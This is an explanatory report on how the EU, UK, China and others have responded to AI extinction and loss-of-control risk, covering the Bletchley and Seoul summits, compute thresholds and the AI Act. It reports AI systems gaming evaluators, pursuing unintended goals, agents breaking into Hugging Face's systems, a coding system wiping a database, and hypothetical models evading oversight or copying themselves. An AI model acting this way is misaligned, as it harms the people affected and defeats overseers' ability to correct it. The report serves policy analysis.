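# How Governments and Companies Outside the United States Have Responded to AI Extinction Risk

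## What extinction risk means in policy, and what a government can do about it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that people might lose control of machines. Governments began to treat the risk as their responsibility in 2023, when leading researchers and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Most of those companies are American. A government in Brussels, Beijing or New Delhi therefore has to decide what to do about a danger that, if real, would probably start in another jurisdiction but still reach its citizens. Responses so far range from a European law with fines to declarations with no legal force.

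### The argument behind the warnings

The argument concerns frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) and the more capable systems that may follow. Developers train these models by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a model can end up pursuing something other than what its developers wanted, which researchers call misalignment.

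The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, describes two ways it happens. A developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. The model may also learn the wrong goal in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

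The worry about extinction comes partly from what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and more freedom of action, and a system that has been switched off achieves nothing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation, resources, information and open options among the things that help with nearly every goal. A system could seek these things without any wish to dominate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiding agents learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place, although controlling the blocks was not their primary objective.

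If the system is more capable than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it could hide its actions, copy itself to other machines and defeat attempts to correct it. People might then die because they stand in its way or because it diverts resources they need to survive.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the reasoning out as six claims about the world by 2070:

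1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on plans of their own.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

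In May 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%. The sixth claim is about disempowerment, which could take forms other than extinction, so someone who accepts all six claims can still doubt that everyone would die.

The fourth claim has drawn the closest criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this settles what an agent will do. Money would also serve most people's goals, but they do not rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument works only if agents want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds the same gap in mathematical proofs that, in simple models of decision-making, most reward functions favour keeping options open. He also asked GPT-4o, an older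 OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

That last exchange is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act otherwise during a task. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, announced an assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that the three ingredients of loss of control that researchers had long warned about had now occurred together in a real system: an aim that nobody intended, enough skill to act on it, and an environment that let the agents do so. Only months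 earlier, in February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said that agents were incapable of the sustained autonomous operation that such scenarios require.

The breach weakens the claim that misaligned goals appear only in toy laboratory systems. It does not show an agent seeking power on the scale that Thorstad's objection concerns. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict severe loss of control, but its members warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

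### Misuse, and the smaller harms

The second route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a model does what its user asks, such as helping a terrorist design a pathogen. It calls for different precautions from loss of control, such as training models to refuse, restricting who may use them and screening orders for dangerous biological material. Progress on one problem can make the other worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a fully aligned system of human-level generality would give whoever directs it an unparalleled concentration of power. The two routes also partly overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control.

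Much of the text of AI laws deals with other problems, such as discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy. A country can have a long AI statute that contains nothing on either route to extinction.

### The words officials use instead

Laws and official reports seldom contain the word "extinction". One reason is probably that no regulator could investigate after an extinction, so a legal duty has to apply to something a company can test for earlier, such as whether a model evades monitoring. Experts also disagree about whether extinction is plausible. Some expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A government can sign a text about controlling AI without taking a side in that dispute.

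In its plain sense, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ on whether people can regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared several of them. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording doesn't require the loss to be lasting, so it could arguably cover a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing.

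The 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report and of the Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of research priorities, both counted an event as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the database case. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a disaster that people could end at enormous cost would count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* resolves this by including cases where recovery is extremely costly as well as those where it is impossible. It leaves aside a slower process in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The UN panel's definition has no recovery condition, so in the same year two expert bodies used the same term for different ranges of events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also keeps the term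 and has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment.

All of these definitions cover extinction, but none requires it. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios and found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions, of which 12 were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, while the others included pandemics, infrastructure failures and war. This proportion doesn't show how likely extinction is, because its cost is unusually easy to calculate, so extinction scenarios passed the filter more easily.

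The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The legal definition, which accompanies *Recital 111* in an online edition of the Act, covers risks that are specific to those models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale. The risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists examples, which include weapons, self-replicating models and problems of alignment with human intent as well as bias and false content. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Human extinction would qualify as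 harm to society as a whole, but the list mentions neither extinction nor some experts' fear of it.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls systemic risk a flexible yet uncertain legal category. The Code of Practice narrows that category. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

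"Catastrophic harm" is an even looser term. It usually means mass death or enormous damage from any cause, so it includes the engineered pathogen as well as disasters from which humanity would recover. It doesn't include a system that is out of control but hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### The instruments

A government can legislate, or it can issue guidelines and technical standards that describe good practice for companies. It can ask developers for company commitments, which are voluntary promises to take stated safety steps. Many developers put theirs in a safety framework, a document that sets out which AI risks to watch for and what to do about them. Governments write such frameworks too. A government can also fund an AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their risks, or join other states in a declaration, which sets out shared aims but has no legal force.

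| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Companies within its scope, often including foreign ones that sell into the market | Depends on the statute: fines, or orders to change or withdraw a model |
| Guidelines and standards | Nobody directly, unless a law refers to them | No penalty of their own; the company may have to prove compliance another way |
| Company commitment | The company that made it, by its word | Lost reputation; the company can also rewrite the promise |
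| AI safety institute | Nobody, unless a law gives it powers | A developer can decline to provide access |
| Declaration between states | The signatories, politically | Diplomatic embarrassment |

The rows overlap in practice. Where a company needs official approval before launching a product, a guideline can work almost like law. In the EU, a voluntary text gains some force from statute. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The Commission may also fine a provider for refusing it access to a model for evaluation, a penalty most safety institutes cannot impose.

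Under guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) focuses on whether companies that signed the Code of Practice keep to it, and may count their efforts in their favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must demonstrate its compliance in another way, such as through a gap analysis against the Code, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also order safety measures or a recall. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

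One limit of this arrangement is that the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to model providers, not to the AI systems that others build on their models, though signatories accept that context matters when they assess a model. After the Hugging Face breach, the UN panel concluded that the problem for governments is shifting from models to agents.

Some people who fear extinction want governments to go further and adopt pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Governments could endorse pacing in a declaration, but enforcing it would require binding law in the countries where the leading developers work. It would probably also require an agreement between those countries, since each would fear falling behind if it slowed down alone.

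### Training compute

A law about the most capable models needs a way to pick them out, ideally before release. Several governments have looked to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A compute threshold is an amount above which a law presumes that a model needs extra safety measures. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

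Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

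The words "used per token" matter because many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Entering the full trillion would give 9 × 10²⁵, about 30 times too high.

Developers can also estimate computation from their hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method within a 30% margin of error. It also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must include the computation for all 100. It does not count the computation that went into a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A small model can therefore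 have much of its parent's ability but a low official figure. *Recital 111* treats compute as an imperfect guide to capability, and provides for adjusting the threshold over time and for designating individual models below it.

### Who builds advanced models outside the United States

As of December 2026, the strongest AI developers outside the United States are Chinese. They are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists DeepSeek, Kimi (from the company Moonshot), Z AI and MiniMax as close behind the frontier, and in mid-2026 put the lag at roughly two to three and a half months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public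 tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The private tests deserve more weight, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. All three comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. "Some months behind" is a fair summary, though the true gap may be nearer the upper end. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

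Open-weight models that soon match closed ones are difficult to regulate. The Commission can order a company to stop offering a model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. If a dangerous capability appears first in a closed American model, governments may have less than a year before anyone with enough hardware can run a model with a similar capability.

Europe's main independent developer is Mistral, in Paris, which publishes the weights of many of its models and trails the American leaders. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. South Korea has LG and Naver, Japan has NTT and Preferred Networks, and India has Sarvam AI. Their AI efforts are smaller, and much of their work goes into models that handle their national languages well. None of them competes at the frontier, so the rules that South Korea, Japan and India write for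 the most capable models will, for now, apply mostly to foreign companies.

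## 2023 and 2024: the first extinction statement and the Bletchley and Seoul summits

### The one-sentence warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people who work in AI had signed by that day, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. The early signatories included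 three Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

The Center kept the text short because a longer letter had just divided the field. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on the largest models. Few people at the leading laboratories signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Meyer's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023).

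Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a sentence that people could sign even if they disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. He told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He also wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of people were worried, because many in the industry had voiced their fears only in private.

The statement was so short that it gave governments little to work with. The German broadcaster DW observed in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that it left out what the risks were, how to reduce them and who should do it. The Center's newsletter explained how the danger could arise, setting out four routes that Bengio had described. Three were misuse, badly specified goals and destructive subgoals. The fourth was that, over a longer period, something like natural selection might favour AIs that look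 after themselves. Bengio recommended forbidding AIs, for now, from pursuing goals in the real world, but no government came close to that at the summits that followed.

### The objections

Some critics thought the statement's vagueness suited the companies. Meyer argued that it advertised the power of their technology while leaving their future options open. Altman's conduct gives this some support. He had called for regulation, but he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's draft AI law before partly retreating. But he had also backed government licences for the makers of the largest models and an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, so it would be fairer to say that he favoured some concrete rules and resisted others.

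A second complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the statement looked like "a media stunt" (*AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*). The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued more broadly that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the firms. It added that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, objected that such critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

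A later essay, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn’t distracted from current harms from AI*, examined whether concern about extinction draws attention away from other problems. It considered five kinds of evidence, including new policies, online searches and funding for groups that work on present harms. Its author found none of them conclusive alone but thought it unlikely that such a distraction had occurred. The author also came to think the dispute unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to argue about.

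Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that a future system might wipe out humanity but denied that preventing this was a global priority, which they said must be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since the companies had not, most signatories presumably thought that runaway AI still required a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They added that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same damage sooner, and that rules focused on rogue AI would entrench the companies that had asked for them.

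This argument is weakest on urgency. A danger that is some years away can still call for work now if the institutions to deal with it take years to build. Hendrycks made that point by comparing AI with pandemics before COVID-19. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 was very far from an extinction event, but it also makes it harder to maintain that loss of control would require an unforeseeable discovery. The worry about company power doesn't depend on timing, and it applies wherever developers write their own safety rules.

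### The Bletchley Declaration

Five months after the statement, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023 it announced an agreement between 28 countries and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States among those countries. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

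The governments first discussed AI in housing, employment, health care and justice, along with fairness, bias and privacy. They then turned to "frontier" models, a term they also applied to some specialised systems. They attributed the danger from these models to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The passage closest to the extinction statement refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

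This was progress, because China and the United States had endorsed the same sentence about unintentional catastrophe. But the wording is vague. "Issues of control" could describe a system that nobody can shut down or one that ignores an instruction. "Catastrophic" need not mean extinction, a word the governments left out without giving a reason.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, which "may differ based on national circumstances". On frontier risks, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The declaration contains no compute threshold, licence, pause or duty to test a model before release, and it does not mention military AI or open-weight models. The governments said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged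 them to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. That request became the basis of the company promises at Seoul.

### The testing agreement without China

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023), the summit chair's statement. The participants were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with ten companies, most of them American. Neither China nor India joined this agreement.

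The participants agreed on the need to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment. Developers would remain responsible for their own tests, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated the models "developed within their countries". The governments planned to share the results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely and securely.

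For most participants, the arrangement depended on that last promise. Japan and South Korea had no frontier developer, so most of the tests that mattered to them would take place in the United States or Britain. The chair's statement reserves the right of governments to protect their own citizens from models that come from abroad, but it gives them no means of obtaining an unreleased model.

The text doesn't explain China's absence, but the reason may be that the tests concern national security and the text refers to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests". China, which had the strongest developers outside the United States, had endorsed the general warning but was not in the group that planned to test models for the dangers it described.

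### Britain's institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute's first task was to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024. In a report to the UK Parliament, ministers called it the first such institute in the world. They also announced a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to tests before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

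In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. It directed the institute towards threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech.

By October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes a project with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident. Officials expect such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They now refer to "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which is much plainer than the earlier phrase "issues of control". They also want a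 way to identify and report near misses.

The institute still relies on companies' consent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised its expertise in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when the company and the institute reach different conclusions.

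Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. British ministers face a trade-off in deciding whether to give it legal powers. Companies that now cooperate voluntarily might share less with a body that could punish them, but without such powers the institute learns only what developers are willing to show it.

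### The frontier law that Britain promised

Before the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election but had not passed such a law by the end of November 2026. The committee stated that the United Kingdom had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment. Part of the delay comes from disagreement inside the government over how far rules should go and which risks they should address, as Breese described in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

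Ministers have instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to it on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a measure that would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

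The two accounts are compatible if the clause grants ministers a wide power that they intend to use for a narrow purpose. How far the clause reaches in practice will depend on secondary legislation, which the government plans to write later and discuss with industry. The House of Commons considered House of Lords amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as passing through Parliament.

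### What the companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

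The commitments turn the general worry of Bletchley into a procedure:

1. **Assess the risks.** A company examines its frontier models across their whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also take account of outside evaluations where appropriate.
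2. **Set thresholds.** The company decides at what point a severe risk would be intolerable unless it can reduce that risk adequately. It explains how it chose the threshold, gives specific examples, and monitors how close its models are. Its home government may contribute.
3. **Plan the safeguards.** The company sets out how it will keep risks below the threshold, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
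4. **Stop if the safeguards fail.** The company continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They promised to assign staff and money to the work and to keep improving their methods. They would report publicly on what they had done, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Even then, they would share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

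Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to copy itself to outside computers and keep running against its operators' wishes. It tests a new model during training, and the model succeeds in some trials. The company isolates its test machines, adds monitoring and tests again. If the risk is still above the threshold, the company must not release the model. If it cannot lower the risk enough, it has promised to abandon the model.

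The promise to stop development matters for loss of control because a model could escape during testing, before a rule that applied only at release would take effect. None of the government texts of 2023 and 2024 contains a comparable promise.

However, the text leaves important choices to the company. In the example, the company decides whether the intolerable rate is one escape in a hundred trials or one in ten thousand. It also designs the trials and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The commitments require a threshold that somebody could check, but they set no common level, so a company with a lax threshold could comply more easily than one with a strict one.

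Another difficulty is that "frontier AI" is defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises with each new release. A model that was at the frontier one year could fall outside the definition the next without becoming any less dangerous. A developer that trails the leaders by some months, as the Chinese and European ones do, could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to it. That argument would go against the spirit of the text, but the wording does not rule it out.

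### Which governments signed at Seoul

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The same governments had joined the testing statement at Bletchley, including Japan and South Korea but not China or India. The Australian government reproduced all three official texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, supports the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and only "notes" the companies' commitments. In an annex, the leaders said they aimed to create an international network to advance the science of AI safety. They planned to share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together.

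The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. India, Japan and South Korea signed it, but China did not. The British government's list of signatories, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), omits China but records that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended but did not join the agreement. Neither account gives a reason. The Chinese government therefore endorsed none of the summit's official texts, although a Chinese company had accepted the commitments there.

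| Text | China | India | Japan | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex, May 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China's absence matters because the ministers were far more specific about loss of control than the governments at Bletchley had been. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without explicit human permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents. On misuse, they singled out models that could meaningfully help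 non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals to discuss before the summit in France. Common thresholds would have addressed the main weakness of the company commitments by letting every firm measure itself against the same standard. But the ministers promised only an "ambition of developing proposals". Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, yet in November 2026 the Commons committee still listed missing risk thresholds first among the gaps in Britain's framework.

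### What the texts could make anyone do

None of these documents is legally binding. Their verbs are "resolve", "encourage", "plan" and "aim", often qualified by "as appropriate". A government that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and then did nothing about frontier AI would disappoint its partners, but it would be hard to name a specific promise it had broken.

The companies' promises are easier to test. Anyone could see whether a signatory had published a framework by the time of the summit in France. Outsiders would find it much harder to establish whether a company has released a model above its own threshold, because they would need the results of its internal tests. A company may also change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly, so it could loosen a threshold that its next model was about to cross and still comply with the letter of the commitments.

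The texts have had more influence through what governments and companies created afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks that twelve developers published after Seoul on 65 criteria, and notes that legislation now uses such frameworks as a source and point of reference. A legislature can attach a penalty to a promise that companies have already made, and those companies will find it awkward to say that they can't keep it.

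In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised not to release AI systems if they could not adequately control the risks. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the principle in October 2026, telling developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but still had no legal power to hold the companies to their promise.

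## The European Union's rules for the most capable models, from 2021 to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to inspect a frontier model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. British ministers lack these powers. The rules behind them were a late addition to the AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy nearly removed them.

### A product safety law meets ChatGPT

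When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it borrowed its approach from EU product safety law, which sets conditions that toys, lifts and medical devices must meet before they go on sale. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set demanding requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications. Most other systems faced few duties or none.

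A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. The same model can write a birthday poem, screen a job applicant or explain a laboratory procedure. The 2021 draft had no rules for such models. National governments added some in their joint position of December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and voted to require developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

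By October 2023 the negotiators were converging on a tier of stricter rules for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and in November they circulated a paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the danger came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology.

Two young companies had a direct interest in the outcome, because duties written with OpenAI and Google in mind would burden small challengers more. Mistral was seven months old, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should return to product safety and regulate applications. Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, made a similar argument in Germany, where it had just announced a funding round of about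 $500 million backed by Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group.

Supporters of rules for models replied that a company building on someone else's model cannot repair a flaw inside it, so regulating only applications would put the burden on the firms least able to fix such flaws. This argument is stronger for loss of control, because a model that escapes while its developer is testing it does so before there is any application to regulate.

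The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and only providers of models with systemic risk would have to do more. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted became a code of practice, but providers could be fined for breaking the law it supports. Observers thought that only GPT-4, and perhaps Google's Gemini, exceeded the compute threshold, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier duties for the time being. President Macron criticised the deal, but France joined the other governments in approving it in February 2024.

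The argument about protecting European champions soon looked weaker. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard the company defended as Europe's independent alternative. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general models the same year.

### Which models the strict rules cover

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A recital included in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the relevant articles, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as the most advanced models improve, the same problem that weakened the Seoul commitments. EU lawmakers added a fixed threshold, under which the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once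 its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would cross the threshold after about 16.7 trillion training tokens. A sparse model, which activates a small share of its parameters for each token, can have a trillion parameters and stay below a third of the threshold. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published sparse models, so a strong Chinese model may stay below the threshold while a weaker, less efficient model crosses it.

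For such cases the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Another criterion, a high impact on the market, is easy to meet because the law presumes it if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

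*Article 52*, also in the Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, notes that under the Commission's guidelines this argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the strict category. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait six months before asking for reconsideration and must give new reasons.

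The Commission must keep the threshold up to date but had not changed it by July 2026. The threshold once covered only one or two American models, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising it would let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, concentrate on the leaders. But a higher threshold would no longer automatically cover some models that are more capable than GPT-4 was when lawmakers chose the number. Improved training methods also mean that the same capabilities need less compute over time. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if officials notice an efficient model in time.

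### What their providers must do

*Article 55* gives the providers of these models four duties:

- **Evaluate** the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- **Assess and mitigate** systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Report** serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
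- **Secure** the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

These duties come on top of the paperwork required for any general-purpose model, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A developer that releases its weights openly can skip part of the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025. For models already on sale before then, they have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

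Article 55 does not set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable or specify a test that a model must pass. Lawmakers left both to the Code of Practice.

### How the Code's safety chapter works

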